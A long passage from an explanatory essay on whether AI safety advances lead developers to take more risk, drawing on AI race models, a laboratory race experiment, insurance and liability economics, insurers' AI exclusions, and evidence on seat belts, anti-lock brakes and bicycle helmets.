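In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing together at the speed of the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

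In the simplest version, the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. The outcome then depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, because either of them would abandon pacing.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not.
- Between the cutoffs, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 1.2, the firms can pace and face no risk. If a new safeguard then makes it much less dangerous to run ahead of the research, and λ drops to 0.4, pacing is no longer stable, and the firms move from no risk to a risk that lasts as long as they race. If alignment research then speeds up so that g is 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing is stable again even though λ is still 0.4. A firm that keeps level with fast safety research gives up very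 little growth, so it gains less by racing ahead.

The switch is so abrupt partly because the firms know the exact level of danger and can see what each other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new models until they deploy them. For intermediate levels of danger, pacing becomes unsustainable if models can stay hidden long enough, because a firm can build a large lead before its rival notices. The difference between the two kinds of advance probably matters outside the model too. Fear of a disaster can restrain developers only if the disaster would hurt them, so a safeguard that limits the damage weakens that fear. Faster alignment research makes it easier for them to be careful.

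### What makes a race more dangerous in the first place

Two other models are about money and market structure, and keep safety knowledge fixed. Their results concern racing, so they don't predict how developers would respond to a safety advance. But they help show when developers will still have some restraint that they could relax.

Jensen and colleagues study how the price of computing power affects safety when each firm divides its computing power between performance and safety. Using an amount X for safety contributes X^α to safety, and using X for performance contributes X^β to performance. (These α and β are unrelated to Fudenberg and Koh's.) The parameter θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a firm doubles the computing power it uses for each purpose, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, safety improves by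 19% when θ is 0.5 and declines by 29% when θ is 2. Cheaper computing power therefore makes identical firms safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if it is above.

A small subsidy to only one firm can make a disaster more likely, while a very large one makes it very unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the favoured firm can be careful and still win. The effect of a very large subsidy depends on the prize having a fixed size. If greater performance were valuable in itself, the winner would have a reason to keep pushing for more. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, and did not prove that they hold in general.

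*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work, affects safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Giving each firm extra resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on how many firms are competing. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, explains that with few competitors, extra resources may improve safety because firms can spend more on both safety and capability. Above a critical number of firms, the effect on safety reverses.

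Firms above that size expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, because a disaster would hit them even if they stayed out and racing gives them a chance to win. Gan finds that crowding has a similar effect in a different setup, where every company has its own computing power. Companies put 11% of that power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the maximum, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then to 81%. But the four companies in this most dangerous race cannot speed up in response to a safety discovery, so by the logic of the performance boundary, risk compensation would not offset any of its benefit.

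### A laboratory race

These models all assume that firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the study. Each participant played a company in an AI race against one other participant.

In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also paid more immediately. Players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 units each if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 units, worth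 £2.

A winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A lower maximum works like a safety advance, since the same behaviour becomes less dangerous. The last column shows the setback risk for a winner who chose Unsafe as often as their group did on average.

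| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices | Setback risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 51% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, the stable behaviour is to start with Unsafe at 60% and with Safe at 90%, so the participants responded less than their incentives would suggest.

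Lower private risk may have led to fewer safe choices in the 10% group, where players chose Safe 36% of the time, compared with about 44% in the other two groups. One figure caption in the paper reverses these results, but the summary statistics are clear. The evidence is weak because the difference is only just statistically significant in simple comparisons and isn't significant in regressions that adjust for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The researchers also added this group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

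Even if the whole difference is real, it offset only about 3% of the reduction in risk. Cutting the maximum from 60% to 10% would have lowered the setback risk from 33.5% to 5.6% if behaviour had not changed, and the risk actually fell to 6.4%. The offset ratio could not have gone above 16% even if everyone in the 10% group had chosen Unsafe every time, because players were already choosing it more than half the time when the maximum was 60%.

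The other player's behavior seems to have mattered more. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and this association was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

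Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. A setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm rivals and the public. The experiment is some evidence against a large automatic response to lower risk, but playing a few rounds for a few pounds is very different from deciding whether to release a frontier model.

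### Whether safety research helps reckless developers

Another argument, from 2026, is that safety research is dangerous because only cautious developers use it. It has four premises:

1. Developers with stronger AI improve it faster.
2. Developers with higher safety standards progress more slowly.
3. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without regulation, cautious developers adopt the precautions that new research recommends and reckless ones mostly don't.

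If all four hold, each new precaution slows the careful developers, so the reckless ones take the lead and then widen it. Total risk rises because a more dangerous developer is ahead. Unlike risk compensation, this doesn't require anyone to become less careful.

The second premise is the weakest, because it holds for only some safety research. If researchers show that a model needs another month of testing, a developer that listens to them loses a month. If they find a way to run the existing tests in half the time, the cautious developer saves time and the reckless one, which was skipping the tests, gains nothing. The safety-performance tradeoff shows a similar benefit to caution. In the table for the two-firm example, careful firms triple their performance as S rises from 2 to 6, while careless firms' performance doesn't change. The same advance cannot both speed up and slow down a cautious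 developer, so anyone worried about both effects has to say which kind of research they mean.

The fourth premise is also too strong. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) points out that companies have commercial reasons to invest in safety, because it protects their brand and helps them avoid lawsuits and regulation. Even a company with no concern for the public would want a method that stops its model from embarrassing it in front of customers. These reasons are much weaker for precautions against a catastrophe that has never happened.

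The argument is therefore most convincing for precautions that are expensive, bring in no revenue and guard against rare disasters. Making these precautions compulsory would force reckless developers to pay for them too. Subsidising cautious developers is less reliable. Jensen and colleagues find that when one firm fears a disaster more than its rival does, helping that firm often improves safety less than helping the rival, because a rival that falls behind cuts more corners to keep up.

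## Checking who bears the cost of an accident

In the two-firm race, careless firms counted only the lost prize as harm from a disaster, while careful firms also counted other harm. How much harm a real developer counts depends partly on its values and partly on who would have to pay for the damage. In the 1960s and 1970s, economists studying insurance worked out much of the theory behind the second factor.

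### Hidden action

Arrow set out the problem in a 1963 paper on medical care. Ideally, insurance would cover only events that the customer can't influence. In practice, carelessness makes a fire more likely, and a patient's bill depends on which doctor she picks and how much treatment she agrees to. Arrow still thought the case for insurance was overwhelming. He noted that many medical policies already made patients pay part of each bill, and that the requirement for doctors to certify that a treatment is necessary provides an imperfect check.

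Pauly (1968) replied in *The Economics of Moral Hazard* that a fully insured patient asks for treatment as if it were free, although the premium has to cover the cost. At that premium, some people would rather go without insurance. A developer that leaves the public to bear the losses from an AI disaster faces no similar restraint. It pays no premium that would rise if it were careless, and the public cannot refuse to insure it.

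Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced moral hazard to hidden action. An insurer or employer sees the result but not the effort behind it, so it cannot set the effort by contract. In one of his examples, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner can pay only according to running time, the best possible contract gets half as much effort as watching him work would. That contract also makes the repairman bear some of the risk, since a well-maintained machine sometimes breaks anyway.

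For accident insurance, the same reasoning leads to a deductible, where the customer pays the first part of any loss. The other remedy is monitoring. Holmstrom proved that any extra information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off if the contract uses it.

Monitoring matters more for AI than for house fires, because a developer could neglect safety for years without a disaster, and its record would look the same as a careful developer's. So even an audit that misses many problems is worth having, as long as something the developer wants depends on the result. A new evaluation is a safety advance that can itself reduce moral hazard, by letting outsiders see how careful a developer has been.

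### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues apply the idea of shifted losses to the decision to deploy an AI system. Their argument has no numbers, but a simple example illustrates it. Suppose a developer gains 10 by deploying a system and can itself lose 100 in a disaster. It deploys if the chance of disaster, p, is under 10%, because 10 − 100p is then positive. Society gains 20 and can lose 2,000, so it benefits on average only if p is under 1%. The dangerous valley is the range between 1% and 10%, where the developer deploys even though society can expect a net loss.

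| Chance of disaster if deployed | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Expected result for society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | −5 | No | 0 |
| 5% | +5 | Yes | −80 |
| 0.5% | +9.5 | Yes | +10 |

The first safety advance makes the system three times safer but leaves society 80 worse off, because nobody was exposed to the system before it. The offset ratio is undefined because the actual risk started at zero. The second advance takes the system out of the valley and leaves society better off than at the start.

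The result is different if the developer would deploy the system anyway. At an 8% chance of disaster, the developer already deploys it, and society's expected result is −140. An advance that halves the chance raises this to −60, and society keeps the whole benefit. In this example, an advance does harm only if it brings the chance of disaster below the developer's limit but not below society's. Someone judging an advance should therefore first ask whether the developer would have deployed the system without it.

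The two limits differ because the developer gets half the benefit but bears only a twentieth of the loss. If it bore half the loss (1,000), its limit would be 1%, the same as society's. If it bore the entire loss, its limit would be 0.5%, and it would hold back some systems that are worth deploying.

A policy can also reduce the developer's gain. Guest and colleagues mention a "Windfall Clause", under which developers redistribute profits above some very high level. If this cut the developer's gain from 10 to 1, its limit would again be 1%. They also suggest licensing, and tight security around model weights so that fewer people can deploy a dangerous system on their own.

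This can also happen before deployment. Guest and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable model might be dangerous during training, so a safety advance could lead a developer to begin a training run that is worthwhile only for the developer.

### When the damage is larger than the company

Making the developer pay for all the damage doesn't work when losses are very large, for a reason Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million, planning a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

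In the valley example, suppose the 100 is everything the developer owns. A law that makes the developer liable for the full 2,000 would then leave the developer's limit at 10%. The limit would fall to 1% only if the developer had 1,000 to lose.

The effect on precautions can be larger still. In Shavell's model, an injurer who is neutral about risk and liable for every accident chooses how much to spend on care, x, by minimising

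x + p(x) × y

where p(x) is the chance of an accident and y is the most he can lose. Society would want him to use the full loss instead of y. Suppose the chance is 0.1 × e^(−x), so that it starts at 10% and each unit of spending removes 63% of what remains. The developer then stops spending when the chance reaches 1/y. With 100 to lose, it spends 2.3 and stops at 1%. With 2,000 to lose, it would spend 5.3 and stop at 0.05%.

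If a public institute halves the starting chance of an accident to 5%, the developer with 100 to lose still stops at 1%, but now spends only 1.6 to get there. This crowding out cancels the entire safety gain, so the institute's work saves the developer money without lowering the risk. Risk falls only if the institute brings the chance below 1% by itself. Greater liability doesn't prevent crowding out, because a developer with 2,000 to lose would also cut its spending, but that developer would stop at 0.05%, which is one-twentieth of the risk.

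The institute does better if it makes the developer's own spending more effective. If each unit of spending now achieves what two did before, the developer stops spending when the risk reaches 0.5%. If it had kept spending 2.3 units, the risk would have fallen to 0.1%, so the offset ratio is 44% rather than 100%.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that this gives a company with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because enough care frees it from liability. In the example, if courts required spending of 5.3, any developer with more than about 740 to lose would comply, even though an accident could cost 2,000. After a safety advance, a negligence rule can stop a developer from dropping its own precautions, as long as courts don't lower the standard. But it gives a developer that complies no financial reason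 to limit how widely it deploys, because that developer pays for none of the harm it causes. Courts would also have to decide how much care is enough for a technology whose worst possible accidents have never happened.

Insurance is another way to make a company consider losses it cannot pay, but such a company has little reason to buy it. If the man with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on his victims. The law can require insurance, and the premium then discourages projects that aren't worth their risk.

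Compulsory insurance may make precautions worse, though. Shavell imagines a power company worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the company trains its operators, the company may train them less than it would with its own $200 million at stake. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken care when they cannot. An insurer could probably verify that an AI company's filter is running, but would find it much harder to tell whether managers take a worrying test result seriously.

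### What insurers have done about AI

Many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators in late 2025 to let them exclude AI from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* attributes the requests to fear of correlated losses. Insurers can normally count on most customers not having an accident in the same year, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

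In January 2026 insurers gained access to standard wording for these exclusions. Jergler (2026) describes three versions in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI.

Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that five large insurers had filed by April to use the standard wording or their own equivalents. By mid-year, a review of state filings had counted 2,369 exclusion records across 49 states. These records don't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer whom Jergler interviewed in July thought this might not become clear until businesses renewed their policies.

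CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from coverage. It argues that many American businesses cannot in practice do what they cannot insure. If so, the exclusions limit how much businesses use AI, and those that use it anyway bear more of the loss themselves. Both effects make businesses less likely to respond to a new safeguard by becoming careless. The exclusions also remove an insurer that might have checked a business's precautions, but this matters less if the insurer wasn't checking them.

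These policies are mostly sold to ordinary companies that use AI, so the exclusions have little direct effect on the developers of the strongest models. The exclusions could even make a safety advance spread faster later. If a better safeguard persuades insurers to cover AI again, businesses that had avoided AI will start to use it. As long as premiums reflect the remaining danger, this added exposure should mostly be worth the risk.

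Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover explicitly into their main commercial policies. The law firm Fasken (2025) found that new AI terms often come with caps or exceptions, and that insurers increasingly look at how a business governs its AI before deciding whether to cover it. Like a deductible, a cap leaves part of the loss with the customer, who pays the amount above the cap.

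Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a narrower policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. The company tests a customer's AI system and covers losses if the system later performs worse than in the test. This cover makes an offset less likely because a customer that drops its precautions risks a higher premium or no cover. OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues for this approach over exclusions. But no insurer could pay for a disaster that costs trillions of dollars, so the approach suits ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes.

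### Liability law and the OpenAI backstop

In 2025 the European Commission abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system's provider or user was at fault. However, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects without proof of fault. The revised directive should make developers bear more of the cost of ordinary accidents, and so make them less likely to offset a safety advance. Developers would still not bear the part of an accident's cost that exceeds their assets.

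A dispute in November 2025 raised the opposite possibility, that taxpayers might bear some of a developer's losses. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told a conference that a federal "backstop" could make the company's computing infrastructure easier to finance. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking one. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout for the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

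Friar was talking about loans, which aren't directly connected with accidents. A guarantee would still matter for safety, because lenders who cannot lose their money have less reason to ask what could ruin the borrower, just as insured depositors have less reason to check whether their bank is sound. It would also help a developer buy more computing power and so expand further after a safety advance. OpenAI did not get a guarantee through this episode, so the dispute gives little reason to expect a larger offset.

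Altman had separately told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He later explained that he meant catastrophes such as a large cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and that he did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. Public help after a disaster does not necessarily create moral hazard for developers. If the government compensates the victims and the developer's owners still lose everything, the owners have as much reason to be careful as before. They have less reason to be careful if they expect the government to rescue the company too.

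### What developers would lose anyway

Developers can reply that they already bear much of the loss from a disaster, whatever the law requires. A sale of employees' shares in October 2025 valued OpenAI, one of the largest, at $500 billion, so its owners could pay for an accident that did $1 billion of damage, and they might lose far more from the damage to its reputation. Executives who caused a catastrophe that killed everyone would die in it too. Staff can leave a company they think is reckless, and they see many actions that are hidden from insurers.

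Suppose these considerations raise the developer's own loss in the valley example from 100 to 500. The highest chance of disaster it will accept drops from 10% to 2%, so it no longer deploys when the first advance lowers the chance to 5%. Society's payoff stays at 0 until the second advance makes deployment worthwhile for everyone. The valley shrinks to the range between 1% and 2%, which most safety advances would skip over.

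The reply holds better for some disasters than for others. Reputation is a weaker restraint when nobody can trace the harm to one company, or when the public blames the whole industry and rivals share the damage. Fear of death restrains only executives who believe the danger is real, and they may also have personal reasons to go ahead. If they hope AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill them, the developer's gain might rise from 10 to 50, returning its limit to 10%.

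The reply is least convincing for disasters that cost more than the company is worth but that its leaders would probably survive, such as an engineered pandemic that killed several million people. Once the damage exceeds the company's value, each further death adds to society's loss but adds almost nothing to the owners' loss. A safety advance against this kind of disaster is therefore especially likely to lead into the valley.

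## Evidence from roads and sport

Trammell's model can give an offset ratio of a few per cent or of 200%, depending mostly on how much restraint people have left to give up. Theory can't settle the size of the response, so researchers have to estimate it from data. Economists have argued about the data on car drivers since the 1970s.

### Peltzman's study

In 1966 the US government began requiring safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded instrument panels, dual brakes and steering columns that absorb energy in a crash. Engineers' studies implied that road deaths would be 20% higher without these devices. Peltzman thought the engineers were wrong to assume that people would drive a safer car exactly as they had driven the old one.

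He described drivers as choosing between safety and "driving intensity", his name for speed, thrills and the like. LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation* turns this into a small model. The driver chooses an accident risk x and gets a driving intensity of S × x, where S stands for the car's safety features. In the simplest case, he maximises

(1 − x) × S × x

The best x is 50% whatever S is. (The textbook uses such an unrealistically high figure only to make its graphs readable.) If S doubles from 1 to 2, the driver doubles his intensity and the risk stays at 50%. An engineer who expected him to drive as before would have predicted a fall to 25%. Trammell's developer with k = 0 behaves the same way, since both have Cobb-Douglas preferences. A driver with other preferences would keep part of the safety gain, so the model shows only that a complete offset is possible.

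Peltzman used the past relationship between road deaths and economic and other variables to estimate how many people would have died without the new rules. The actual number of deaths was no lower. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

Drivers would only need to take moderately more risk to produce such a result. If deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices, with driving unchanged, the devices cut deaths by about 17%. A 20% increase in serious crashes is enough to cancel that reduction.

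Peltzman also looked at who died. Seat belts don't protect pedestrians, so if belted drivers take more risks, more pedestrians should be killed. His national figures over time implied fewer deaths inside cars, more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. But this pattern didn't appear when he compared places instead of years. In a monograph from the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) found the evidence broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking, a much weaker claim than a complete offset.

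### The critics

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data. He objected, for example, that Peltzman counted motorcyclists among the people outside cars whom reckless drivers endanger, although motorcyclist deaths can also rise because more people ride motorcycles. When Robertson allowed for this and dropped some measures that he thought distorted the results, regulation appeared to have saved lives, and he saw no effect on pedestrians.

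*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt Peltzman's equations and found them unstable. This is a serious problem because his main result is the gap between forecast and actual deaths, and an error in the forecast looks just like a change in driving. The critique also found that his conclusions about young drivers disagreed with their accident records.

Later economists used similar methods and got smaller offsets. Crandall and Graham found some compensation in national data, but the devices' direct benefits were much larger. In *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offset. But in other studies, published in the early 1990s, Garbacz found that higher seat belt use was associated with no fewer deaths, or even with more. Since one economist got such different answers from this kind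 of data, it probably can't settle the question.

In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman calls his own study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still thinks that safety rules provoke some offsetting response, and says his critics mostly dispute its size.

### Seat belt laws

American seat belt laws offer a much better test because states passed them at different times. New York's came first, in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years or so. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav could therefore compare states that had just passed a law with states that had not. Their data covered all 50 states and Washington, DC, from 1983 to 1997, and included how many people in each state wore belts.

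People are more likely to wear seat belts where driving is dangerous, and this can make belts look harmful. In a simple comparison, a 1% increase in belt use went with 0.11% more deaths among people in cars. When Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, the same increase went with 0.05% fewer deaths. Using only the changes in belt use caused by seat belt laws, they found a reduction of 0.13%. They also reproduced some earlier results that seemed to show compensation, which disappeared after the same correction.

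Cohen and Einav found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. About 35,000 people inside cars and 5,000 outside them died each year. A law that cut deaths inside cars by 5% would save 1,750 people, so deaths outside cars would have to rise by 35% to cancel the benefit. An increase that large would be hard to miss. The saving inside cars also already accounts for any extra crashes that belted drivers had.

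A partial offset is harder to rule out. The government expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, while Cohen and Einav's estimates imply only 1,500 to 3,000. If careless driving explained the whole gap, the offset ratio would be between 46% and 73%. But part of the gap may arise because the people most likely to obey a belt law are cautious drivers, who crash less often and so are saved by belts less often. Pedestrian deaths would help detect careless driving in towns, but not speeding on an empty motorway, where drivers mainly endanger themselves.

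In Canada, seat belt use rose from 16% to 77% when Newfoundland began enforcing a belt law, but barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Researchers observed drivers' speeds, the gaps between cars, stopping at amber lights and left turns in front of oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that people in Newfoundland slowed down on expressways. In a 1994 experiment, however, participants drove faster and less carefully when they wore a belt.

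*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which allow a fine only if the police stopped the driver for something else, had smaller and less certain effects.

The benefit of the stronger laws didn't fade. In one analysis, deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the year a law took effect and almost 9% lower after four or more years. If drivers had gradually taken more risks because they felt protected by their belts, the benefit would have shrunk over time, though rising belt use could have hidden some of that.

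Most of the estimates by Anderson and colleagues show no effect on people outside cars. But when the team gave more weight to states with larger populations, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside cars after a state had strengthened an existing law. So there may be some compensation, but it's too small or too uneven to show up consistently.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can keep steering while braking hard. They worked very well on test tracks, and one study of past crashes predicted that fitting them to every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10% to 15%.

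*Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, by Aschenbrenner and Biehl, describes the best-known test, which took place in Munich. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. The two groups had different kinds of crashes but about the same number. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also studied how the drivers accelerated, behaved and thought about risk. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

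Random assignment means the result can't be due to cautious drivers choosing the safer cars. The result implies an offset ratio of about 100% when compared with the German forecast. This comparison is rough because the forecast covered only severe crashes, and a trial with a single group of taxi drivers could miss a benefit of about 10%.

Taxi drivers also gain more from a fast trip than most people. The American road safety agency, NHTSA, lent six cars fitted with recording instruments to ordinary drivers for two months at a time, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. It found no significant difference in speed, acceleration, steering, following distance, lane changes or overtaking. With so few cars, the study could easily have missed a small change, and a month may be too short for people to get used to new brakes.

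Other studies did find changes. Drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to follow the car ahead more closely, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Another taxi study, *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), examined which kinds of safety measure people adapt to. *Meta-analysis of the safety effect of electronic stability control* (af Wåhlberg and Dorn, 2024) cites that study and the Munich trial as evidence that drivers adapt to anti-lock brakes. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) compared individual drivers in Washington State and found that neither airbags nor anti-lock brakes significantly reduced collisions or injuries, even though safety-conscious drivers were more likely to have them. They concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips.

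Crash records are harder to interpret. In an early evaluation, NHTSA found that cars with anti-lock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads but ran off the road more often. The drivers who ran off the road could have been going faster, but they could also have braked hard, found that they could still steer, and swerved. The British transport laboratory TRL found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the brakes worked. TRL suggested that younger men might be physically better able to use them. If so, the brakes were less useful than engineers had expected, and drivers weren't taking more risks. In the offset formula, the engineers would have overestimated f, and g would be unchanged.

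### Stability control and partly automated driving

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car begins to skid. It is the most successful of the recent car safety devices, which makes it a useful comparison with anti-lock brakes. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn combined 23 studies and found average reductions of 38% to 75% in the crashes the system is meant to prevent, such as rollovers and running off the road. Police-reported crashes of all kinds, except those used as a comparison, fell by about 18% on average.

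Risk compensation may make stability control look more effective than it is. Researchers rarely know how far people drive, so most of the studies use the number of other crashes, usually rear-end collisions, as a proxy for distance. Suppose two similar groups of cars travel the same distance. The group without stability control has 100 rollovers and 100 rear-end collisions. The group with it has 60 rollovers but 125 rear-end collisions, because its drivers have started to follow other cars too closely. Researchers would usually compare the ratios of rollovers to rear-end collisions, which are 1 and 0.48, and report a 52% reduction in rollovers. The true reduction is 40%, and total crashes have fallen by only 7.5%.

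Keall and Newstead (2021) avoided this weakness by counting crashes per registered vehicle in Australia and New Zealand. They found that cars with stability control had 64% fewer rollovers and about 9% fewer crashes overall.

If drivers adapt over the years, longer and later studies should find smaller benefits. Af Wåhlberg and Dorn found a slight decline of about 0.45 percentage points for each later year and 0.1 points for each extra year that a study lasted, but they call the evidence very weak. They also point out that the same decline would appear if careful people had been the first to buy cars with the system. None of the studies recorded how long each driver had been using it. In a separate analysis of fatal crashes in the United States, af Wåhlberg and Dorn found much smaller benefits, which fits either explanation.

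Drivers can also respond to cars that steer and keep their distance automatically by watching the road less, even though they are supposed to keep watching it. In a month-long trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, published in 2021, drivers who used such a system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. The trial had only 20 volunteers, and the researchers measured attention rather than crashes. The change came with practice, so a test of new users would have missed most of it.

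### Car racing

NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, required drivers to wear a head and neck restraint. Pope and Tollison (2010), quoted by Econlib, found that this almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race increased. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) had also found that NASCAR drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, but injuries still fell.

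The drivers clearly changed their behaviour but lost very little of the benefit. If the restraint prevented 95% of serious injuries per crash, for example, doubling the number of crashes would give an offset ratio of only about 5%. The ratio is worse for everything the restraint doesn't protect. Each extra crash wrecks cars and endangers people near the track, who are in the same position as Peltzman's pedestrians.

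As Trammell's motor-racing example suggested, a little extra speed is worth far more to a racing driver, who may gain a place and prize money, than to a commuter. A racing driver's rivals get the same restraint at the same time, so he faces the same pressure to use it as the firms in the two-firm race. He also drives the same tracks many times, so he can judge quite precisely how much faster he can go for a given increase in risk.

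### Bicycle helmets

*Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets make cyclists reckless, as opponents of helmet laws often argue. It classed 18 as giving no support to risk compensation, three as mixed and two as supportive. In ten of the studies, people who wore helmets behaved more safely than people who didn't.

The two supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One measured how closely cars passed the researcher when he cycled with and without a helmet. In the other, people inflated a balloon on a computer screen while wearing a helmet or a baseball cap, and those in helmets took more risks. Neither study observed cyclists taking risks on the road.

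The count of 18 to two is still less decisive than it sounds, because most of the studies compare people who choose to wear a helmet with people who don't, and careful people are more likely to wear one. Helmets could make wearers a little bolder and still leave them more careful than non-wearers. Only three studies measured the same cyclists with and without a helmet.

In two of the three experiments, people who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while other riders went the same speed either way. The researchers took this as support for risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues disagree, because slowing down without a usual helmet doesn't show that people speed up when they first start wearing one. Their objection holds for the first weeks of a new helmet law. But regular wearers have had years to get used to their helmets, so their slower riding without one could also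 be a sign that they adapted slowly.

In the third study, Fyhri and colleagues (2018) addressed this by having cyclists ride with and without a helmet in random order, and by giving those who didn't usually wear one time to get used to it. These cyclists rode no more slowly when they took the helmet off. Evidence from a helmet law is similarly reassuring. In the Australian state of New South Wales, helmet use among people aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77% after the law came in, and cyclists became slightly more likely to obey traffic rules.

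### Testing risk homeostasis

Wilde's theory implies that the offset ratio should eventually reach 100%, unless a safety measure changes people's target level of risk.

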